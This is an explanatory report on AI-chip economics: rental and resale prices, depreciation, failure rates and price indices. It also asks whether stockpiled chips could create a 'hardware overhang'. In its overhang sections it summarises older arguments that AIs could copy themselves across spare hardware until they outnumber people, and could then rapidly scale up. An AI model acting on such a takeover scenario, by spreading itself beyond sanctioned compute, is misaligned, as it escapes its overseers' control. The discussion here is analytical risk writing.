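# AI Chips as a Store of Value, and Whether Stockpiled Chips Create a Hardware Overhang

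## What do "store of value" and "hardware overhang" mean when applied to AI chips?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Companies use these chips to build AI models (training) and to run the finished models (inference). In late 2026, some older chips rented for more than they had at the start of the year, while new ones worth billions of dollars sat in warehouses without electricity to run them.

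These facts invite a comparison with gold. Like gold, chips might be a store of value, meaning an asset that an owner can hold and later exchange without losing much purchasing power. The facts also raise the worry of a hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but is not yet used for the most capable AI, so that capability could rise quickly once it is. The first idea comes from economics and the second from writing on AI risk, and joining them requires several assumptions.

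### The chips and how to count them

While an ordinary processor works through complicated instructions a few at a time, an accelerator performs thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI models, because training or running one mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the largest seller, developed its accelerators from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images on screens. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

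Each generation of Nvidia's recent data-center chips does more work per chip than the last and, usually, more per dollar and per watt. The A100 appeared in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The H200, which followed in 2024, pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia scheduled Blackwell's successor, Rubin, for 2026.

Chips differ so much in performance that analysts count them in H100-equivalents instead of units. The database *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many accelerators the main designers have sold. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as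 about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. For example, the H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because its peak arithmetic speed matches the H100's, although its extra memory lets it run many models faster. Most of the database's estimates also come with a range in which the high end is about twice the low end. The database aims to count delivered chips, whether or not they have been switched on. A world total in H100-equivalents therefore includes any delivered chips sitting in warehouses, and can't be used by itself to determine how much of the hardware is running.

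### Three figures for what a chip is worth

The rental rate is the price of using one chip for one hour. It is charged by hyperscalers (very large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips). The resale price is what a used chip sells for. The book value is the chip's value in its owner's accounts, which is the purchase price minus depreciation to date.

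A chip's book value follows a depreciation schedule. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip and spreads the cost evenly over six years. After three years, its accounts will normally value the chip at $15,000, whether a buyer would then pay $10,000 or $25,000. If the company had chosen a four-year schedule, it would have charged $7,500 a year against its profits rather than $5,000 for the same chip. Accounts can therefore make chips look more or less durable than their resale prices suggest.

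A chip's rental rate and resale price can also diverge, because the rental rate reflects how scarce computing power is now, while the resale price reflects all the use the buyer still expects to get from the chip. In a temporary shortage, rent can rise steeply while buyers, who expect better chips next year, offer little more for the hardware. A rise in an old chip's rent is therefore good evidence of scarcity but only indirect evidence that the chip has stored value.

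### The tests of a store of value

One traditional function of money is to store value, but metals, land and shares can also do this. Economists look for several properties in a store of value, and each raises a specific question about chips.

A store of value must first be durable. A chip can lose value through wear or through obsolescence, when newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Keeping a chip sealed in its box prevents nearly all wear but does not prevent obsolescence.

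A good store of value also costs little to hold. This carrying cost consists of interest, storage, insurance and loss of value. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the $30,000 chip costs $2,400 a year in interest alone. New supply should be limited too, because if producers can respond to a high price by making much more of the asset, the price will tend to fall back. For chips, the relevant supply is computing power, which grows when factories make more chips and when designers make better ones.

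The last two properties make an asset easier to sell. Its units should be interchangeable, like ounces of pure gold, so that buyers don't need to inspect each one. There should also be a market where owners can sell quickly without a large discount. Two new H100s are nearly identical, but buyers often want a whole working cluster, whose price also depends on its servers, network and location.

An owner gives up no income by leaving gold in a vault, but storing a chip also means giving up the rent it could earn. At an illustrative $2 an hour, an owner who could have rented out a chip all year gives up about $17,500 by leaving it in its box, before subtracting electricity and other running costs. That is several times the interest bill. A chip can therefore be a poor store of value in a warehouse even if it would be an excellent investment in a data center, and a company has a reason to hoard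 chips only if they keep their value in storage.

### Where the idea of a hardware overhang came from

The overhang idea is older than all of these chips. By 2010, several AI researchers and commentators had forecast that processing power exceeding that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software took much longer.

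Sandberg explained their answer in a summary of their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If software is the easy part, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as a machine that can run it is barely affordable. The project will be using about as much hardware as it can pay for, so it will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for new hardware. If software is the hard part, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough to run a human-level AI. When someone finds the missing insight, there will be far more computing power than one AI needs, and its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang", and concluded that human-level AI could come early and gradually or late and suddenly, but that it is hard to argue coherently that it would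 come late and gradually.

The pair leaned toward thinking software was the bottleneck. Sandberg noted that since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument with Anna Salamon in 2012 and restated it briefly in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Bostrom used the term "computing overhang" for large amounts of cheap computing power that are already available when the software for general intelligence arrives. They argued that AIs could copy themselves across the existing hardware until they outnumbered people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

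Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, fitted the idea into a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because adding computers is easier than inventing better methods. Bostrom thought that buying more hardware for a system that had just reached human level might easily increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending on how little it had used before. A program that runs on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand.

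The argument is most open to attack on that condition. In an online reading group on the book, a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a project would reach human level with little hardware if hardware was cheap and helpful, since developers would presumably have exploited it already. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, but added that someone would then have to explain the sudden change. The objection is stronger now because leading developers train their models on enormous clusters and compete for more, which is much closer to Sandberg's early and gradual case than to the late and sudden one. If there is an overhang now, it must have some cause other than researchers failing to use the hardware they had.

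### Three versions of an overhang

Later writers have used the term more broadly. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), found no consensus on its meaning and advised people to avoid it or define it each time. Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate for a standard definition was the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. For AI chips, it helps to separate three situations by where the spare computing power is.

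The storage version concerns undeployed chips, which a buyer has paid for but not yet installed and powered. The press also calls them "dark GPUs". The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first productive use. The literature from 2010 to 2014 was about a different case, in which computers lacked the right software, whereas a chip in a warehouse may lack only a building and a power connection. A new algorithm can spread to every suitable machine in days, but each site needs its own supply of electricity.

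In the reassignment version, which is closest to the original idea, owners switch chips already in use to more capable AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies the future of AI, describes large quantities of hardware that owners can divert to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. The hardware might come from ordinary cloud computing, inference on older models, or a training run that has just ended. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 10,000 GPUs, and that the finished model could run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training stopped. Reassignment needs no new buildings, but it takes computing power away from the chips' previous work.

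In the pause version, chips accumulate while a law or an agreement holds AI development back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the concern with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before, and capability rises very fast or even jumps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a similar warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. These chips could be in storage or busy with permitted work. The pause version is distinct because a political decision holds the chips back and could release them all at once.

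All three versions need a measure of size. AI Impacts suggests orders of magnitude of training computation, which measures the overhang relative to what developers already use. The dollar value of the idle chips is a poor measure. Suppose stored chips have a fifth as much computing power as the chips now running. They could be worth a lot of money, but switching them all on would raise total computing power by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. If a single developer held the whole reserve, however, its largest training run might grow several times larger.

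### The argument in four links

The route from chip prices to a sudden jump in AI capability runs through four claims:

1. AI chips keep their value.
2. Because they keep their value, companies hoard them.
3. Because companies hoard them, a large and hidden reserve of computing power exists.
4. When its owners put the reserve to use, AI capability could jump.

Each step in this argument can fail separately. Chips may lose value quickly once supply catches up with demand, even if they rent for high prices during a shortage. If they do keep their value, companies may still not hoard them, because leaving a chip idle means giving up the high rents that support its price. If companies do hoard, the reserve may be small compared with the computing power already in use, or outsiders may be able to estimate it from sales and electricity data. Even a large, hidden reserve may come into use too slowly,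 or add too little to AI capability, to cause a jump.

The later claims can also be true when the earlier ones are false. A company whose data center is a year late will have chips in storage even if they lose value every month, so undeployed chips do not show that anyone is hoarding. Reassigning chips already in use could produce a jump without any stored chips. Chip prices are most relevant to the first claim, and a high price today is only weak evidence for it unless we know what sets the price.

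## What decides the price of a used AI chip?

A used AI chip is worth what it can still earn. Its buyer will collect rent, pay for electricity and upkeep, and eventually sell the chip for scrap. The buyer could have invested the same money elsewhere, so a dollar of rent that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar today. Discounting each year's income for the wait, and adding up the results, gives the most that the buyer should pay:

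Price = the sum, over years t = 1 to T, of (rent in year t − running cost in year t) ÷ (1 + d)^t, plus scrap value ÷ (1 + d)^T

Each year's rent is the rental rate multiplied by the hours rented. Here d is the discount rate and T is the number of years the chip stays in use. A company that uses its own chips can apply the same formula, because owning them saves it the rent.

Economists have long valued computers by their expected future rents. In *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), Karl Whelan set the price of a new computer equal to its discounted future rents, with an allowance for physical decay. The calculation starts with today's rental rate, but later rents have to be forecast, and most disagreements about what chips are worth come from differences in those forecasts.

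### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and is rented 80 percent of the time. Running it costs $0.60 an hour whether or not it is rented, the discount rate is 12 percent, and the scrap value is too small to matter. In the first year the chip brings in about $19,200 and costs about $5,300 to run, which leaves about $13,900.

If rents then fall by 25 percent a year, the chip is worth about $26,000:

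| Year | Rent per hour | Income after running costs | Value today of that income | Value of the chip at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.74 | $13,900 | $12,500 | $26,000 |
| 2 | $2.06 | $9,100 | $7,300 | $15,100 |
| 3 | $1.54 | $5,500 | $3,900 | $7,800 |
| 4 | $1.16 | $2,800 | $1,800 | $3,200 |
| 5 | $0.87 | $800 | $500 | $700 |

If rents stay flat, five years of income from the chip are worth about $50,000. If rents halve every year, the chip is worth about $16,000 and its owner retires it after two years. The first value is about three times the second, though both cases start from the same rental rate.

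The share of hours a chip is rented matters as much as the rental rate. Running costs barely change when a chip has no renter, so a drop from 80 to 50 percent of hours rented halves the first year's income after those costs. With rents falling 25 percent a year, the chip would then be worth only about $10,000. Friedman argues in *The GPU Risk No One is Managing* that the risk of unrented hours outweighs all the others an owner takes on.

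Quoted rates can therefore overstate what a chip earns. *The GPU Revenue Ladder* (Tunguz, 2026) compares the on-demand price of a B200 in October 2026, $8.77 an hour, with SpaceX's income from renting out a large fleet of AI chips. SpaceX had negotiated prices of about $5.27 per chip-hour but took in only $2.44. The comparison is rough because SpaceX's chips are not all B200s, but putting $8.77 into the formula for every hour of the year would badly overvalue the chip.

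### Why working life is a result

The owner should switch a chip off for good once its rent no longer covers its running cost, even if the chip still works. In the example, the chip has a renter only 80 percent of the time, so the owner has to charge at least $0.75 an hour to cover a running cost of $0.60. If rents fell 25 percent a year, the rate would reach $0.65 in the sixth year, so the owner would run the chip for five years. If rents halved each year, the rate would reach $0.69 in the third year, so the owner would run it for two. If rents stayed flat, the rate would never fall below $0.75, so stopping the sum at five years is arbitrary. Ten years of flat rents would be worth about $79,000.

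Whelan added this retirement rule to an older model in which computers cost nothing to run. In the older model, a firm would never scrap a machine that still worked, though real firms often did. The rule also explained why most kinds of computing equipment lost value faster as they aged. Physical wear was an unlikely cause, because much of the evidence came from IBM machines sold with service contracts, under which IBM repaired or replaced anything that wore out.

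The table shows the same acceleration. Rent falls by 25 percent every year, but the chip's value falls by 42 percent in the first year, 48 percent in the second and 59 percent in the third. This happens because each year leaves fewer years of income, and the fixed running cost takes a larger share of the falling rent. Real AI chips seem to lose value in a similar way. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, fitted curves to the used prices of two older Nvidia chips, the V100 and the A100, and found that both lost value at an increasing rate. However, their sale price data begin three to four years after each chip's release, so the early part of each curve is based only on the launch price.

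The retirement date also depends on which running costs the owner can avoid by shutting the chip down. Epoch AI's cost model of a large US data center assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the site draws 1.14 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses. On those assumptions, an H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. The rest of the server adds to this, but most of the $0.60 in the example must cover space, cooling equipment, staff and repairs. An owner who has already paid for the building and has no better use for the space can ignore some of these costs. If the avoidable cost were $0.20 an hour, the chip whose rent falls 25 percent a year would stay in use for nine years instead of five.

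Many analyses instead assume a lifespan at the start. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Anyone who argues that chips are cheap to own because they last seven years is also making an assumption about rents in years four to seven.

### Competition from newer chips

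Personal computers show how strongly new models can reduce the value of old ones. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Dunn, Doms and colleagues, 2004) found that PCs lost roughly half their remaining value with each year of use. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) compared the new and used prices of 1,170 models made by Compaq and Gateway. Most of the loss came from the falling cost of buying equivalent computing power new. The second-largest cause was obsolescence in a narrower sense, because new software and networks made old machines less useful. Age itself had a negligible effect once the study accounted for both causes.

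AI chips face both kinds of loss. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the H100 with the GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Using 8-bit numbers, the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as much text per chip as the best H100 setup. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process directly, the gap grew to 32 times. Yet the GB300 cost only about 70 percent more to own and run.

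In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief executive, put the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. By a rough calculation from that figure, a GB300 would cost about $2.40 an hour. If anyone could buy as many GB300s as they wanted, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.14 an hour to match the GB300's cost per unit of text. That is well below the running cost in the example, so the H100's owner would scrap it.

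Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, predicted in *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s in data centers short of power would make no economic sense at any rental price. Kshirsagar expected used chips to still sell, but at prices too low to justify the five- to six-year useful lives that companies assume in their accounts.

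The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, and 17 is near the top of the range. For training, SemiAnalysis calculated in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, had to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to be the cheaper choice. Software can also make old chips faster after they are sold. Analysts quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) say better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch.

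New generations arrive every year or two, so this kind of loss tends to come in jumps. Friedman reports that lenders who accept GPUs as collateral typically value them at 40 to 50 percent below their stated worth, partly for this reason and partly because few used chips are sold.

### Shortage and better models

The calculation above assumed an unlimited supply of new chips. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that if Nvidia could make enough of its newest chips for everyone, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But he said factories can't make enough and data centers can't install them fast enough, so customers who can't get a new chip will pay for an old one according to what they can earn with it. According to Patel, some AI developers had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips were already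 about two years old.

The shortage begins with limited factory capacity. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for the most advanced production lines at TSMC, which makes most AI chips, to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. Memory was also short. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel broke down the roughly threefold annual growth in AI computing power. Better chip designs and processes multiply computing power by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and the diversion of advanced production from phones and other devices to AI by 1.8. The last source will soon run out, because AI's share of TSMC's leading production process is on course to rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027.

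Chip owners gain more from a shortage when AI models improve. Dylan Patel compared GPT-4 with its much more capable successor GPT-5.4. The newer model does less arithmetic for each token (one of the word fragments that language models read and write), so an H100 can produce more output with it, and customers value that output more. By this reasoning, an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier.

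In an extreme version of this argument, Dwarkesh Patel said that if an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, or about $28 an hour. Even if that rent then fell 25 percent a year, the chip in the example would be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Millions of artificial engineers would probably lower the price of engineering, although Patel doubts they would lower it much. Chip owners also have to share the gain with the companies that make the models. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year, and concluded that AI developers were capturing most of the new value. Some of that value reached chip owners, since the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen 40 percent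 from its low in October 2025.

The argument from better models also depends on the shortage. A better model runs on new chips too, and usually much faster. If new chips were plentiful, competition would push the price of the model's output down toward the cost of producing it on the newest hardware, and the rent of an H100 would fall however capable the model was. Better models can raise the value of old chips only while factories and power companies fail to keep up with demand. Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges that past predictions of lasting scarcity have often failed because producers and users found ways around it, but argues that chip supply responds much more slowly than metal supply.

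### Open-weight models on old chips

Demand for old chips comes from customers who don't need the newest hardware. Many of these customers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on the cheapest suitable chip. They don't have that choice with a closed model, because its developer decides where it runs.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), published by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, makes the fullest case that this demand prolongs the life of old chips. Ornn first compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones. Among models with similar scores on a general test of ability, the cheapest open-weight model typically completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a closed one. There were exceptions, and the best closed models scored higher than any open-weight model in the sample.

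Ornn then calculated what it costs to run an open-weight model on rented chips of different ages, using on-demand rents from 1 September 2026. The table gives the cost per million tokens of output under ordinary rather than perfect use:

| Chip | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $0.75 | $0.29 |
| H100 (2022) | $0.68 | $0.64 |
| H200 (2024) | $0.81 | $0.98 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $0.39 | $0.47 |

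The B200 is easily the cheapest chip for running Llama-2-70B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The A100, the oldest chip in the comparison, is the cheapest for gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model that uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters at a time. This may be partly because sparse models need relatively little arithmetic, and newer chips have improved most in arithmetic speed. The A100's low rent also helps. These results are uncertain, though, because the A100 and H100 measurements for the sparse model come from different outside testers with different setups, and Ornn only estimated the A100's cost on the dense model.

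The rental market gives some support to Ornn's case. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though listed capacity grew by 13 percent and the on-demand rent rose by 20 percent. Ornn says that this doesn't prove open-weight models were the cause, and a general shortage would have had the same effect. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that H100 rents and use rose after recent releases of open models, which is a more direct hint of a link.

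Ornn also publishes estimated prices for contracts of different lengths, which imply the rents expected in later years. For the fourth and fifth years, the implied rent is 74 percent of the one-month price for an A100, 47 percent for an H100 and 31 percent for a B200. These ratios correspond to yearly declines of about 7, 17 and 25 percent. At a 17 percent yearly decline, the H100 in the worked example would be worth about $34,000 and would work for seven years. However, these contract prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them.

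### Hardware failure

A broken chip stops earning rent, so the risk of failure lowers the rent an owner can expect in later years. The best data on failures come from large training runs, but they mostly record interruptions, and in many of those cases the chip still works after a restart.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. Faults in the GPUs' main memory were the most common cause, at 23 percent of all interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused another 7 percent. If each server held eight GPUs and each of these memory and computation faults destroyed a chip, about 3 percent of the chips would be lost each year.

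Shilov did similar arithmetic on an earlier Meta run in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* and got about 9 percent a year. Both calculations probably overstate permanent losses. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, and at least ten were of kinds that a restart or reset normally clears. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, so a used chip's history matters to its buyer.

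Other measures are harder to compare. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair, but those rates cover hardware in general. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) calculated that Nvidia's warranty claims reached 0.9 percent of product sales in the last quarter of 2025, nine times the rate a year earlier. More expensive repairs explain part of that rise.

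The evidence on how many chips survive for years comes from older machines. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Over 95 percent of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years. Modern chips draw far more power and may not last as well.

Even the 9 percent figure would reduce the value of the H100 in the example only from $26,000 to about $22,000. Obsolescence is the larger danger, because the owner would lose $10,000 if rents halved each year instead of falling 25 percent.

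### Why limited power cuts both ways

When a data center already uses all the power it can get, every old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use, so the owner has to compare chips by income per kilowatt. In the example, an H100 earns about $1.59 an hour after running costs in its first year. A new chip that draws twice as much power would displace two H100s, so it would be worth installing only if it earned more than $3.18 an hour after covering its running costs and purchase price. As H100 rents fall, that threshold falls too, and the owner may remove chips that still make a profit. According to Goedecke, Titan's operators replaced it for this kind of reason while it could still run.

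Many older buildings can't take the new equipment, though. The chips in a GB300 rack draw about 100 kilowatts in total, while the eight H100s in a typical server draw less than 6. An air-cooled hall with modest wiring would need rebuilding to hold such racks. Its old chips aren't taking space that newer ones could use, so they can stay as long as their rent covers electricity and upkeep. This may help explain why Google, according to analysts who spoke to Ma, still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity.

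A shortage of power supports the rental price of chips that are already plugged in, because new chips can't compete without electricity. It does much less to support the resale price of a chip that someone has unplugged. Princeton CITP notes that the buyer of a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that the companies that have these are largely the ones selling old chips.

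Cheap electricity makes used chips worth buying for more people. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran it for a year. An equivalent cluster cost about $22,000 in March 2026, against $600,000 for a server with eight B200s. But the V100s used so much more energy per token that they made economic sense only where power was cheap. On a large model, counting the whole cluster, they also produced only about as much output per dollar of hardware as the B200s, so their low purchase price gave them little advantage.

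### A chip in a crate

Storage would preserve a chip's value if wear were the main cause of loss. Suppose rents stayed flat and a chip could work for exactly five years before wearing out. Storing it for a year would only delay the $50,000 of income, at a cost of about $5,400 in today's money.

Obsolescence makes storage far more expensive. If rents fall 25 percent a year, a chip that spends its first year in a crate is then worth $15,100, the same as one that was in use the whole time. The owner loses the first year's income and can't make it up by running the chip a year longer, because its rent will fall below its running cost on the same date either way. Today, a chip that must wait a year for power is worth about $13,500 instead of $26,000, and one that must wait two years is worth about $6,200.

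An owner who expects rents to rise still has no reason to leave a chip idle if there is power to run it. Running the chip this year barely reduces what it can earn next year, so the owner can collect rent now and still benefit from the rise. Unlike a barrel of oil, an unused hour of computing can't be saved and sold later.

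## Have AI chips held their value so far?

In the first half of 2023, a one-year contract for an H100 cost about $3.05 an hour. If rents had then fallen by 25 percent a year, as in the worked example, a new contract would have cost about $1.30 by April 2026. The actual price was about $2.40, a fall of only 8 percent a year. But in October 2025, before a few months of shortage pushed rents up, the price was $1.70, a fall of about 20 percent a year since early 2023.

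### The H100 from 2023 to late 2026

These prices are midpoints of the ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range covers the middle half of the contract prices in the firm's survey. SemiAnalysis also calculates a composite index, which combines the survey with prices from many cloud providers and marketplaces:

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
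|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

In 2023 and early 2024, AI developers wanted far more H100s than they could get. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) puts the peak hourly rent near $8 in early 2024, while Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* puts it at $7 to $10 at the chip's launch in 2023. Customers who committed for a year paid less than half as much. Princeton CITP wrote in late 2025 that H100 rents had fallen 70 percent from their peak, but that figure was for short-term rates. One-year contract rates had fallen 44 percent, and they are the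 better guide because most renting is on terms of six months or longer.

Rents fell as more neoclouds competed for customers, and Amazon reportedly cut its H100 price by 44 percent in June 2025. Rents later rose, although most observers had expected them to fall further once Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains why. Open-weight models and software agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code created new demand, which took up most of the spare capacity in January and February 2026. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, so server makers raised prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI developers also renewed the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent an H100 for any length of time.

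The composite index hardly moved during those months, although the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third between January and March. On-demand providers usually change their prices only when too many of their chips are idle or nearly all are taken, so in a shortage the posted price may stay the same even when no chips are available. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February.

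Rents for H100s on one-year contracts fell by about a fifth over three years, from $3.05 to $2.40, or by 28 percent after inflation if consumer prices rose by 3 percent a year. In April, Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* repeated Dylan Patel's statement that H100s were worth more than they had been three years earlier. The rents don't support that, but Patel's argument was about the value of the chip's output, which may well have risen.

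Short-term rents were higher by the autumn, though they swung widely. The price-data company Silicon Data recorded an H100 rate of $2.10 in December 2025. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's rate as $3.28 on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, and another measure at $2.95 in late November. These figures come from different indices, but rents probably rose by roughly a third or more over the year.

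### Newer chips gained more

The rents of newer chips rose much further in 2026. The first three columns of prices below are Ornn's, as reported by 정 and by Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*. The last comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index:

| Chip | Early March | Late April | 7 September | 28 November |
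|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | – | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $2.03 | $3.15 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | – | – | $10.85 |

Figures for the A100 are thinner. Silicon Data recorded $1.35 in December 2025, and Philpot found listings from $1.29 to $3.43 in early 2026.

In early September, the rent from one hour on an H100 would have paid for 29 minutes on a B200. By late November, it would have paid for about 19 minutes. Some of that drop may come from the switch of index, but Silicon Data's prices also suggest that older chips lost value relative to newer ones. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost, reports that the B200's spot rent rose 28 percent between May and November, clearly more than the rents of the H100 and A100. So the H100 gained value in dollars during 2026, but lost value measured in the computing power those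 dollars could rent.

### Why the price indices disagree

Silicon Data's figure of 28 percent is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows the B200's rent nearly doubling between late April and late November. The publishers' figures often differ this much because each publisher measures something different.

SemiAnalysis gets its contract prices by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It checks the answers against completed deals, including some it arranged itself. The survey covers the part of the market where most of the money is spent, but SemiAnalysis runs it only once a month. The firm updates its composite index every hour and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausible jumps, and if a source stops reporting, it carries the last price forward for a limited time.

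Ornn's index counts only completed transactions, so it excludes offers that nobody accepted. Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn describe it as the first computing index built this way (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). However, its prices are spot prices, for capacity rented at short notice, and a fairly small number of urgent customers can move them a long way.

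Silicon Data (2025) launched its daily H100 index with 3.5 million price points from rental platforms, which it adjusts for differences in how the chips are set up. It also separates neoclouds from hyperscalers. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to its indices, gives a neocloud rate of about $2.60 for the H100. The two groups charge very different prices. In October 2025, Microsoft listed a single H100 at $6.98 an hour while specialist providers charged less than $3. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that the largest clouds had mostly held their rates while smaller rivals cut theirs. An index's level therefore depends partly on how much weight it gives each group.

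*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares two October measures of H100 rental prices, one 29 percent higher than the other. The lower, $2.74 an hour, comes from completed neocloud rentals and gives more weight to large ones, which are often discounted. The higher, $3.53, is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, so a small company with a few expensive chips can count as much as a large one. An owner estimating income should start from the lower figure, while a small customer who needs one chip today may pay closer to the higher one.

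When CF Benchmarks (2026) launched another H100 index in July, it wrote that no single transparent reference price was widely established. A rise or fall within one index is reasonably good evidence about the market, and much better evidence than a change calculated from two different indices. Several of the comparisons people make about 2026 use two different indices.

### Resale prices

Used chips don't have a public exchange. The most favorable evidence on their prices is Barkr's resale index, which rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026. Barkr combines public listings with its own transaction records and uses a regression with a separate baseline for each chip model, so a shift in sales from A100s to more expensive H200s doesn't by itself raise the index. At 3 percent annual inflation, the real increase would be about 12 percent.

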